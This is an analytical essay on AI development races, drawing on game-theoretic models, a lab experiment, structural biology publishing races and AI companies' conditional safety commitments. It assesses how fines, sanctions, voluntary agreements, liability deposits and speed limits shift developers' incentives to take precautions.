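The selection threshold describes the behavior that imitation produces over many races. These volunteers played once, against one stranger, and never saw which strategies had earned other people the most, so they could not copy them. The experiment is strong evidence against using the threshold to predict how newcomers behave in their first race, but much weaker evidence about an industry in which the same firms have competed for ten years.

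Most participants also switched between careful and fast play, and, as in the earlier 100-round race, briefly skipping precautions can raise a player's earnings considerably. Against an always-careful rival, at a maximum risk of 90%, a single fast step in nine rounds raises average earnings from 59 units to about 99. So when players can adjust as they go, always being careful is never an equilibrium in this game, whatever the risk. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that, even with the two copying strategies described in the first section, competition should still switch to careful play at a maximum risk of about 60%. The first group's maximum risk was close to that level, which might have blurred the contrast a little, but the 90% group was well above it and still went fast more often than not.

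The researchers then fitted an imitation model to the results. In the best fit, players try a strategy at random 5% of the time, and the selection strength, β, is 0.01. At that strength, a player copies somebody who earned 50 units more with a probability of 62%, compared with 50% if their earnings were equal. The model therefore matches the data only if its players barely respond to earnings. A population that ignored earnings would make half its choices fast at every level of risk, which isn't far from what the volunteers did. I don't think the fit adds much support for the thresholds, especially as the researchers chose the model's strategies after looking at the data.

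### Reacting to the rival

The rival's last move mattered more than the level of risk. In the simplest regression that includes past moves, a fast move by the rival multiplied the odds of a fast reply by about 2.4. A player with a 45% chance of going fast after a careful move would have a 66% chance after a fast one. This fits the conditional strategies in the race models. Tit-for-tat rules are also among the strategies people use most often in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

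It is unclear how strongly players react to their rivals' moves. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered regression allows each pair its own general tendency to go fast. In that regression, when a player had just been careful, a fast move by the rival raised the odds of a fast reply by only about a third, and the effect was of borderline statistical significance. Some of the apparent reaction to rivals may therefore be a lasting difference between pairs. The strongest predictor was the player's own last move, and people who had just gone fast against a careful rival tended to switch to careful.

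The paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, overstates its evidence. When both players had been careful in the previous round, a player who was further behind was more likely to go fast, but this effect is significant in only one of the two full regressions. After a player had gone fast, the estimates suggest that being further behind was linked to a slightly lower chance of going fast again. If position has a single effect across all situations, players who were ahead went fast a little more often.

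The rules, rather than fear, may also explain part of any effect of falling behind. Losers never suffered a setback, so a player who expected to lose could go fast without risk and collect the higher income. At a maximum risk of 90%, a player who starts carefully and then copies an always-fast rival finishes second with 16.6 units, while the winner averages 11.8. A real company that finishes second can still harm its customers. The same questionable rule made conditional safety look good in the long-race calculation, so the experiment is worth repeating with losers also facing the risk.

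All the results about past moves come from exploratory analysis and show associations, not causes. Each move depends on everything both players have done before, so the regressions can't isolate the effect of the last move. Together, the recorded factors explain very little of the variation in individual choices. A regulator could use the experiment to argue that rivals' conduct deserves attention alongside the level of risk, but not to predict what a particular company will do next.

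Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should aim to reduce competitive pressure. That may well be right, but every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show what happens when the pressure is lower.

### Other contests

Earlier experiments did vary competitive pressure. In a review of them, Fernández Domingos and Han report that people often take more risk when doing so improves their position relative to others, when they are unlikely to win otherwise, and when more of the reward goes to the winner. The last finding supports the earlier calculation in which the selection threshold fell from 0.78 to 0.52 when a latecomer received a third of the prize.

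People sometimes follow the theory closely. In Nieken and Sliwka's *Risk-taking tournaments* (2010), two players each chose between a safe and a risky strategy, sometimes with one starting ahead. The theory predicted that their choices would depend on the size of the lead and on whether their luck was correlated, and the players mostly behaved as predicted. The game had one decision and no accumulating risk, so the best choice was easier to see than in a race of unknown length.

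Genakos and Pagliero (2012) studied professional weightlifters, who announce the weight they will attempt, so their risk-taking can be measured separately from their performance. Those in the middle of the ranking took more risk than the leaders or those far behind. If companies behave the same way, a regulator should worry most about the developer just behind the leaders, since one with no hope of catching up may settle for a safe result.

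### Racing to publish in structural biology

Laboratory games with £2 prizes do not show whether professionals cut corners when their careers are at stake. Some of the best field evidence comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish each one first. They deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, an archive that records objective measures of each structure's quality. Most industries have no comparable record, because outsiders seldom see how careful a company has been.

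In Hill and Stein's model (*Race to the Bottom*, 2025), scientists decide how long to let a project mature. More time improves the result but raises the chance that somebody else publishes first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush them and do them worst. Consistent with this, protein structures that looked more promising in advance drew more competition, took less time and were of lower quality.

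Hill and Stein found a smaller drop in quality on promising structures among scientists whose jobs make them less concerned with publishing first. This suggests that competition caused at least part of the drop. If the only cause were that important proteins are harder to work on, these scientists' work should have suffered just as much.

Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the low-quality structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. Part of this loss is outside harm, because it falls on other scientists who build on the structures as well as on those who rushed.

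This supports the general idea behind the race models, that people give up quality for speed when a rival might finish first. But the results don't suggest a level of risk at which a whole field switches from careless to careful. Scientists in the model choose how much time to spend, so care declines gradually as competition grows. A poor protein structure can also be corrected later, and scientists might behave quite differently if hurrying put them at risk of losing their laboratory.

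The race is also much less winner-take-all than its participants believe. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) compared the winners and losers of races to publish the same protein structure. The losers were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all, and about 20% less likely to appear in a top journal. Hill and Stein also surveyed 877 structural biologists, who put their chance of losing such a race at 27%. According to iSchools, an association of university information schools, they greatly overestimated both how likely they were to lose and how much it would hurt them.

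Mistaken beliefs like these can matter more than a precise estimate of the speed factor. As a rough example, suppose finishing second makes a project worth 20% less, so the loser gets four ninths of the total reward. With a speed factor of 1.5, the formula for a shared prize gives a selection threshold of 0.40. Competitors who believe the loser gets nothing will behave as if it were 0.78. At a risk of 60%, a regulator using the true rewards would expect these competitors to take precautions, but they would skip them. Before relying on a selection threshold, a regulator should ask developers what they think second place is worth. If they are too pessimistic, publishing the real figures might make them more careful at almost no cost.

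### Firms under financial pressure

In the race models, a developer's financial health plays no part in its choice. Studies of airline and workplace safety suggest that it should. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose found that less profitable US airlines had more accidents, particularly among smaller airlines. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Cohn and Wardlaw found that workers' injury rates rise with a company's debts. Injuries also increase after a company's cash flow unexpectedly drops and decrease after it unexpectedly rises.

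The second study is more convincing on cause and effect because it looks at changes in cash flow. Bad management might leave a company with both large debts and many injuries, but it is a less likely explanation for injuries falling when the company unexpectedly receives money.

The threshold formulas can account for this if the safety cost, c, includes the difficulty of raising the money. A dollar spent on precautions costs more than a dollar to a company that can't borrow and must give up something more urgent. Such a company also has fewer assets to lose, which raises its break-even risk for the reason Shavell gave. If a regulator calculates one threshold for a whole industry, the financially weakest firm may still skip precautions long after the others have adopted them. Neither study is about a race, though, and a company can be short of money without a rival close behind.

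### AI companies' promises about their rivals

Some AI companies have published what they intend to do if a rival is less careful, which comes close to announcing a strategy in the race model.

In the model's terms, Anthropic originally promised to be always careful, regardless of what its rivals did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy required the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

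Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. One executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted from TIME in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). The newest version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

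The policy now ties Anthropic's commitments to the state of the race:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as the lead lasts |
| Every relevant competitor can make such an argument | Match or exceed their level of safety, and delay if necessary |
| One competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
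| A competitor goes ahead without comparable safeguards | No specific commitment to delay, though Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause |

The last row combines the policy's silence about careless rivals with a general statement about cases it doesn't cover.

Anthropic's commitment to match its competitors resembles conditional safety in a race with several developers, where one fast rival is enough to release everyone else from being careful. But a conditionally safe developer in the model is careful until it sees a rival go fast, whereas Anthropic's commitment begins only when it has "strong evidence" that all its competitors are careful. If the company is unsure, it isn't bound. The difference is large in an industry where companies can't see each other's precautions.

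In other ways Anthropic is more careful than the strategy in the model. It lists protections that it expects to maintain whatever anyone else does, so it wouldn't drop all its precautions because a rival was careless. Its commitment to delay when it has a clear lead also fits Roussel and colleagues' finding that a developer in the lead has less reason to race than one that is behind.

The two commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or that dramatically accelerate AI progress. The test for acceleration includes a doubling of the rate of progress, largely because of AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so the commitments could soon apply.

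OpenAI reverses the burden of proof. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company says it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective. If OpenAI is unsure what a rival has done, its existing requirements stay in place.

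The protection offered by the condition about overall risk depends on where the danger comes from. If the most reckless developer determines the risk for everybody, as in Polborn's model, then once a careless rival has released its system, almost any relaxation by OpenAI would leave the overall risk unchanged and satisfy the condition. If each company's system can cause a separate accident, a relaxation adds to the total risk, and the condition would be much harder to meet. OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

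The clause may not last. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still applied the existing framework to the company's newest model.

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a firmer position that month in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*: "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Taken literally, that would leave little room for the 2025 clause. A regulator should give the clause more weight than the post, since it is part of the framework that the company applies to its models.

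A company can keep a promise that depends on a rival's conduct only if it knows what the rival has done. The volunteers in the experiment saw every move, but OpenAI acknowledges in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that it makes safety decisions without knowing what standards its rivals apply. Such a company may copy what it fears its rivals are doing, and the biologists' survey suggests that these fears tend to be exaggerated. Audits could supply this information, if regulators can make them work.

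### What the companies have done

The companies' recent conduct is more careful than the winner-take-all calculation predicts. For four developers, that calculation put the selection threshold at 0.89 or higher, and few people think the risk is close to that high, so competition should have ruled out voluntary delays. Yet OpenAI says that its training pause in September hurt its competitive position, and Amodei said that no safety incident prompted Anthropic's pretraining delay in November. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Scripps News reported.

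Several of the adjustments in earlier sections could explain this. A disaster that harms every developer lowers the thresholds to a few per cent in some cases. Second place in AI appears to be worth a lot, and a delay of a few weeks gives up far less than always being careful would. Precautions can also bring benefits that offset part of the loss. Anthropic, for example, used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. With so many possible explanations, we can't tell from the delays which threshold is right, but a regulator who had used the simplest formula to predict these companies' behaviour would have been wrong.

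Careful behaviour may also spread by imitation, because of rewards that the race models leave out. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In the model, this would add a reward for careful developers and lower the selection threshold. The evidence is one executive's account of his own company's influence, so it can't show how large the reward is.

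Public replies to his September call for a slowdown fit the same idea. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that Altman quickly pledged to give independent evaluators the access that Amodei had proposed. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but wanted to work through the details. But players in the experiment responded to moves that had already changed the race. A pledge is easy to make, so a regulator should wait to see whether the evaluators get access and what they may publish.

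The delays are also a fairly weak test, since a company with a lead of several months can wait six weeks and stay ahead. If a company held back a finished model while a rival was already selling a better one, that would be much stronger evidence that developers take precautions even when the race models predict they won't.

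## Setting penalties, rewards and monitoring to move the threshold

A fine lowers the payoff from going fast, and a reward raises the payoff from being careful. Either one lowers the risk probability at which precaution becomes the developer's better choice. A regulator that has decided to act must work out how much to change the payoffs, and what happens if its risk estimate is wrong.

### How large a penalty has to be

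A short race between two developers with a speed factor of 1.5 and a risk probability of 0.4 is in the dilemma zone. A careful developer with a careful rival earns 0.5 B/W per round, where B is the prize and W is the number of rounds a careful developer needs to finish. If it goes fast, it earns (1 − 0.4) × 1.5 = 0.9 B/W per round. A penalty has to remove the difference of 0.4 B/W in every round. Since a fast developer finishes in W/1.5 rounds, the penalty over the whole race is 0.4B/1.5, or about 27% of the prize.

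More generally, let φ be the expected penalty for going fast throughout, as a share of the prize. With a careful rival, a developer does best by being careful when

**p > 1 − 1/(2s) − φ**

Raising the expected penalty by 1% of the prize therefore lowers the best-reply threshold by one percentage point. The selection threshold falls slightly faster, to 1 − 1/(3s) − 4φ/3.

A penalty φ of 1/(2s), which is a third of the prize when s is 1.5, lowers both thresholds to the collective threshold, 1 − 1/s, and can be set without estimating p. Developers then go fast when that is better for the pair and take precautions otherwise. The penalty works because, in each round, it takes from a fast developer as much as a careful rival loses by missing its half of the prize.

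The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. At a risk of 0.4, the fine depends on inspections as follows:

| Chance of catching a fast developer, per round | Chance over the race | Fine needed, as a share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 12% | 213% |
| 1% | 49% | 55% |
| 5% | 97% | 28% |

If inspectors have a 5% chance of catching the developer in each round, they will almost certainly catch it before the end, so extra inspections would hardly reduce the fine needed. If the chance is 0.2%, the fine has to be more than twice the prize, and a developer that owns little else can't pay that.

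The table also assumes that a developer can pay the fine after a disaster. If the disaster leaves the developer with nothing, only a successful developer pays, and the expected fine after a success has to be 44% of B. A developer whose only asset is the prize can't pay more than B, so no fine is large enough unless inspectors have at least a 44% chance of catching it during the race, or about 0.9% per round.

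The expected penalty needed also depends on the number of rivals and the value of second place. With five developers, it rises from 27% of the prize to 47% at the same risk, because a developer gains more by skipping precautions while the others take them. If second place is worth a third of the prize, two developers need a penalty of only about 7%.

### What the law charges now

California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

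Anthropic's revenue was about $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. If the prize were worth that much, a penalty of 27% would be about $9.3 billion.

| Law | Maximum fine at $35 billion in revenue | Share of the prize | Fall in the best-reply threshold, if detection is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.003% | 0.003 percentage points |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.009% | 0.009 percentage points |
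| EU AI Act | About $1 billion | 3% | 3 percentage points |

The EU's maximum fine would lower the best-reply threshold from 67% to 64%, which could change the decision only of a developer already close to the threshold. A California court would have to find more than 9,000 violations for penalties to reach $9.3 billion. The prize is probably worth more than one year's revenue, which would make the effects of these penalties even smaller.

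The fines also punish different conduct from that penalized in the race model. Both state laws mainly require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Qi (2026) notes in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* that SB 53 requires disclosure but not testing of a model's quality. A developer can therefore legally skip a precaution it never promised to take.

Breaking these laws can cost a company more than the fine. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, and losing European customers for a few months could easily cost a leading developer more than 3% of its turnover. Bad publicity might cost even more. A regulator should include these losses in φ, weighted by how likely it thinks they are.

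The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. According to Gan, it commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. It therefore adds nothing to φ on its own. Its audits could still make careless companies more likely to be caught, which would make other penalties more effective, and could lead companies to do more safety work. In Gan's model, making every laboratory spend 25% of its computing power on safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54% if the race continues, and to about 4% if the laboratories also coordinate their speed.

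### Sanctions and rewards between rivals

Careful developers can also put pressure on a fast rival themselves. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* that these developers might report the rival's misconduct to the authorities or refuse to work with it. In the model, such a sanction slows the rival from the next round on, and the developer that imposes it slows down too.

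A sanction can work even if it hurts both sides equally. Suppose a careful developer halts its own project to cut a fast rival to a quarter of its speed. The rival still wins, but it needs about 264 rounds instead of 67, so the prize is worth much less per round. Under the condition derived by Han and colleagues, the selection threshold is then about 0.56, compared with 0.78 without sanctions.

That result depends on averaging the prize over the rounds. If developers care only about the total they earn, winning late is as good as winning early, so this sanction doesn't affect their incentives. A fine still would, because it reduces the total as well as the average.

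A more efficient sanction lets the careful developer win. If punishing slows it by 0.3 and its fast rival by 1, they advance at speeds of 0.7 and 0.5, respectively. Going fast is then no longer worthwhile at any level of risk, so rivals become careful even at a risk of 10%, where two fast developers would each have earned 69.3 per round instead of 51. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

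A careful developer can reward a careful rival by helping it move faster, for example by sharing staff or knowledge, though this slows the helper. If the help adds 1 to the rival's speed and takes 0.5 from the helper's, the selection threshold falls to 0.67. Han and colleagues found that sanctions usually reduce fast development at least as much as rewards do, except when a reward slows the giver a lot but speeds up the recipient far more.

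Rewards didn't cause over-regulation in Han and colleagues' simulations, because helping died out. A developer that accepted help without giving any did better than one that gave it. Once helping had disappeared, fast development could return, which is what the group wants when the risk is low. The researchers conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows the risk, and that sanctions suit technologies with a known high risk, such as new aircraft and medical products.

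This advice doesn't carry over easily to subsidies, because the government still has to pay them when developers take precautions. A subsidy changes a developer's decision in the same way as a fine, and a large enough one will also make developers careful at a risk of 10%. But subsidies are expensive. At a risk of 40%, the government would have to pay each careful developer 0.4 of B/W per round for W rounds, or 80% of the prize for the two of them. When a fine works, developers take precautions and never pay it.

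### When is a rule too strict?

Han, Santos and colleagues argue in *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development* that incentives are much harder for regulators to get right in a technology race than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The group always gains from more cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a regulator can hardly encourage it too much, whereas in a race the group gains from more precaution only if the risk is above the collective threshold.

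With a speed factor of 1.5, for example, an expected penalty of half the prize lowers the best-reply threshold to 0.17 and the selection threshold to 0.11. At risks between 0.17 and 0.33, a developer whose rival takes precautions then takes them too, although the pair would earn more if neither did. If only developers' earnings mattered, this penalty would be too high.

Harm to outsiders can justify a rule that makes both developers careful. At a risk of 20%, the rule costs each developer about 7% of the prize. The expected harm to other people is larger than that if a disaster would harm them by more than about a third of the prize. For a product that could kill thousands of people, the harm might be many times the prize, and a penalty that looks excessive in the race model would then be too low.

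Defenders of speed can reply that delay harms outsiders too. If a medicine would save 3,000 lives a year and a safety test takes four months, waiting for the test would lead to 1,000 deaths that the medicine could have prevented. If there is a 20% risk of a disaster that the test would prevent, the test saves lives on balance only if the disaster would kill more than 5,000 people. At a 1% risk, the disaster would have to kill more than 100,000.

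Tan considers the losses from delay finite and recoverable, and accepts somewhat overly strict rules when the alternative might be global ruin. Deaths among people waiting for a medicine are not recoverable, but a large enough potential disaster still justifies delay. A 1% chance of killing a million people means 10,000 expected deaths, ten times as many as the delay for testing would cause. The case against strict rules is therefore strongest for technologies that bring large benefits and can cause only limited accidents, and weak for a product that users could easily wait for and that could cause a catastrophe.

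### Penalties for broken promises

A regulator can avoid judging the risk by letting developers decide whether to accept a rule. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) proposed this in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* because data on the risk are usually scarce. In their model, two developers can agree before the race to take precautions in every round. If either refuses, neither is sanctioned for skipping precautions to go faster. If both agree and one skips them anyway, its rival or an institution slows it down.

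The important strategy is to offer an agreement, keep it if the rival signs, and go fast if the rival refuses. Two developers that both follow this strategy each earn the careful payoff. If the rival openly refuses, both go fast and earn the same as any other fast pair. Signing is therefore better than refusing exactly when two careful developers earn more than two fast ones, that is, when p is above 1 − 1/s. The agreement lowers the selection threshold to the collective threshold, as a fine of the right size does.

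Simulations by Han and colleagues fit this reasoning. At low risk, most developers go fast and refuse to sign the agreement. At the intermediate levels of risk where precautions need support, most sign, keep their promise and punish anyone who doesn't. At high risk, most take precautions without an agreement. Han later compared this arrangement with unconditional sanctions and found that both reduce unsafe development in the dilemma zone, but only unconditional sanctions suppress it where the group gains from speed.

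If sanctions are weak, some developers will sign an agreement in order to exploit partners who keep it. A signatory's monetary gain from cheating is largest at the collective threshold, where it is a third of the prize if s is 1.5. The expected penalty for breaking an agreement should therefore be about that large.

SB 53 already contains something like this mechanism, since it allows fines for large developers that break their own published safety frameworks. The maximum fine of $1 million is far too small to deter cheating in a race for billions. A company can also rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did.

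Voluntary agreements have two weaknesses that larger penalties wouldn't fix. First, developers still need to know the risk, even though the regulator no longer does. In the simulations, developers learn by copying whoever earns more over many races. Real companies may get no such practice before the first disaster, and a company that believes the risk is 10% when it is 60% will refuse to sign. Second, developers have no reason to sign an agreement that protects only other people, so voluntary agreements can't replace rules for products that endanger the public.

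Industries with more than two developers need an agreement that takes effect only when everyone has signed. Otherwise, if four out of five developers stayed careful and the fifth refused, the fifth would take the whole prize. Under such an agreement, one refusal means all five go fast, so the developer that refuses gains nothing from its rivals' restraint. Competitors find this threat credible, but it is alarming for everyone else because a single refusal makes all five developers careless.

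### How closely to watch

Fines and agreements both depend on someone noticing when a developer skips precautions. In a short race, the effect of monitoring depends mostly on the size of the fine, but in a long race monitoring can work without a fine because developers who are caught lose customers.

Regulators can make up for infrequent inspections with longer penalties. Han and colleagues analysed a version of the model in which a developer caught by customers developing unsafely loses its income for that round and many later ones. If these rounds make up a large part of a long race, the result is the same as if customers caught unsafe development every time. A regulator with few inspectors could therefore suspend a product for a long time instead of checking it constantly.

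When risk was high and the race was long, developers in this model had the highest average earnings with an intermediate chance of detection. This is probably because a few developers keep trying fast development however strict the monitoring is. At a risk of 60%, a pair of fast developers earns 0.6 each per round if the chance of detection is 50%, and nothing if detection is certain. A careful pair earns 1 each in both cases. So once monitoring is strict enough to keep most developers careful, making it stricter mainly lowers the earnings of the few who still try fast development.

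That is a weak argument for less monitoring, because it includes unsafe developers' income as a benefit but leaves out their victims. A better reason to stop at an intermediate level is that inspections cost money, and the model doesn't include that cost. In the short-race example, raising the chance of detection from 1% to 5% per round halves the necessary fine, but raising it further has almost no effect.

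Monitoring can also make the end of a race more dangerous. Tan expects developers to slow down if they can verify that their rivals are years away from finishing. But a developer that learns its rival is about to finish may release an unsafe product to avoid losing everything. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with a way of sharing the prize, so that the loser has less to fear.

### Liability and a share for the loser

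In Tan's race, the harm from a shared disaster doesn't affect the choice to go first. Liability makes that harm matter again by making the developer that deploys the technology pay an extra amount that its rival doesn't.

In the earlier example, deployment costs 10, the technology works safely with probability 0.8, and a disaster costs each side 1,000. Without liability, a developer gains from deploying first when the prize exceeds 12.5. If both sides' losses are counted, deployment is worthwhile only when the prize exceeds 512.5. Tan shows that raising the developer's threshold to that level requires liability of 2,000, twice the cost of a disaster to one side, because the model has two parties. If a disaster also harmed people outside the race, liability would have to cover their losses too.

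A developer can't pay after a global catastrophe, and no court would be left to collect the money. Tan therefore wants developers to deposit the money before deployment, for example in an escrow account. This also solves the problem of penalties larger than a company's assets, but only if the company can raise the deposit. Tan accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller deposit still helps. With a deposit of 1,000, the developer in the example would deploy first only if the prize were worth more than 262.5.

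The deposit might not have to be so large. In Tan's formula, the developer loses it only after a disaster, which has a probability of 0.2. In the accompanying proposal, however, the developer loses it for deploying the technology without an independent safety certificate, whether or not there is a disaster. Losing 400 for certain deters as much as a 20% chance of losing 2,000, so a deposit of 400 would be enough. The regulator would then depend on the certificate being reliable and would need to know the risk to set the amount, whereas with liability that applies only after a disaster, it needs to estimate only the harm.

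Another way to reduce the pressure is to share the prize. Tan discusses a windfall clause, an advance agreement to share exceptionally large profits. In the example, giving the loser a third of the prize would raise the deployment threshold only from 12.5 to 37.5. Raising it to 512.5 would require giving the loser 48.8%. Sharing the prize therefore works less well here than when the risk is private.

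### Waiting periods and minimum standards

Qi argues that imposing a waiting period to slow a race makes products worse. Under this rule, a developer announces that its product is ready and then has to wait before releasing it. In Qi's model, a product improves during development, but the developer can't change it after the announcement. The model predicts that developers will announce earlier by the length of the wait, so they release a less finished product on the same date as before.

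Qi calls the paper preliminary, and this result doesn't seem to follow from its assumptions. If every developer has to wait three months between announcing a product and releasing it, everyone's income arrives three months later, and announcing first brings the same advantage that releasing first did. Developers should therefore announce on the date they would otherwise have released. The product would reach the public three months later and be no better or worse.

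The prediction does make sense if some rivals don't have to wait. Suppose that the first developer to release gets 60% of the market, that money loses value at 10% a year, and that development closes the gap to a perfect product at a rate of 100% a year. By Qi's formulas, developers release after 8.6 months, when quality is 51% of the maximum. A developer with a three-month wait then has to announce after 5.6 months to release at the same time as a foreign rival with no wait. Its product has only 37% of the maximum quality and does about 65% more harm than the rival's.

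Even a waiting period that covers everyone makes a product safer only if somebody uses the time to test it and can then demand changes or refuse permission. If the wait applies only to release, a developer can still use the product internally, which may be where the race matters most for AI.

A minimum standard doesn't have this problem, because it ties release to quality rather than to a date. Qi finds that the right standard can produce the best result for society, while one that is too high causes unnecessary delay. The EU AI Act comes close to this approach by requiring extra evaluations and incident reports for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which include those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Qi points out that the European bodies responsible for the technical standards have repeatedly missed their deadlines. Until developers know what a standard requires,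 it has the same effect as a waiting period of unknown length. Developers can also release first in countries that have no such standard.

Qi also considers a tax equal to the harm that a release does to society. The tax makes developers count that harm, but they still release too early because it leaves the reward for beating a rival in place. In the race model, too, a regulator needs two measures to correct both problems. Liability for harm to outsiders covers the victims' losses, and a fine of B/(2s) covers what a fast developer takes from its rivals.

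### Limits on speed

A speed limit removes most of the reason to skip precautions. Suppose that a regulator holds every developer in the 100-round race to the speed of a careful one. A developer that skips precautions then ties with its rival and shares the prize, so it gains only by saving the safety cost of 1 per round. At risk p, it earns 52 × (1 − p), compared with 51 for being careful, so it does best to take precautions at any risk above about 2%. Without the limit, the best-reply threshold is 67%.

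The limit has to be strict, because a developer that can secretly move just 1% faster than its rival takes the whole prize, and the best-reply threshold then returns to about 50%. A limit on chips or computing power would be easier to check than a limit on progress, but it wouldn't slow research in proportion. In Gan's model, halving the share of computing power that laboratories use for research lengthens the most dangerous period only from 18 months to 22, because the laboratories keep adding chips and reach each later stage with more computing power.

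Speed limits are the clearest case of a rule that does harm if the risk is low, because they slow all developers whatever the danger and make users wait longer for the product. Speed limits make most sense when a disaster would be shared. Gan, and Fudenberg and Koh, found that the limit also has to either bind every developer or depend on progress that rivals can see.

### Choosing when the risk is uncertain

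A fine of B/(2s) is robust to errors in p, but a regulator can still get the speed factor wrong. Suppose it assumes s is 1.5 and sets an expected penalty of a third of the prize. If s is really 1.2, the best-reply threshold is 0.25 and the collective threshold is 0.17, so developers go fast at some levels of risk where the pair would prefer precautions. If s is 2, the best-reply threshold is 0.42 and the collective threshold is 0.50, so the penalty is slightly too strict. In both cases, the two thresholds differ by less than ten percentage points. An error in the value of the prize could be much more serious, because people disagree far more about what winning is worth than about how long a safety test takes.

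All these results come from models. Fernández Domingos and Han list commitments, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns among the extensions researchers have yet to study with human players. Since the volunteers in their experiment hardly responded to a change in risk from 60% to 90%, a regulator shouldn't assume that developers will respond precisely to a fine calculated from the same payoffs.

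The table compares the instruments for a short race, except where a long race is noted. The dilemma zone lies between the innovation zone below it and the compliance zone above it.

| Instrument | Where it suits | What happens if the estimate of p is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fine of B/(2s) | Dilemma zone | Very little, because its size doesn't depend on p |
| Larger fine | Dilemma zone, and innovation zone if outside harm is large | Suppresses useful speed if the risk is lower than estimated |
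| Subsidy for precautions | Dilemma zone, if fines are hard to collect | Same as a fine of equal effect, and wastes public money in the compliance zone |
| Voluntary agreement with sanctions | Dilemma zone, if outside harm is small | The regulator's error doesn't matter, but developers who underestimate the risk won't sign |
| Monitoring without fines | Dilemma zone of a long race | Reduces developers' earnings if the risk is lower than estimated |
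| Liability after a disaster, with a deposit | Any zone, if outside harm is large | Very little, but an error in the estimated harm matters |
| Waiting period without tests | None | Causes the same delay at every level of risk |
| Minimum standard | Dilemma zone, and innovation zone if outside harm is large | Delays a harmless product, or lets a dangerous one through |
| Speed limit for everyone | Dilemma zone, especially for shared disasters | Causes a long and costly delay if the risk is lower than estimated |
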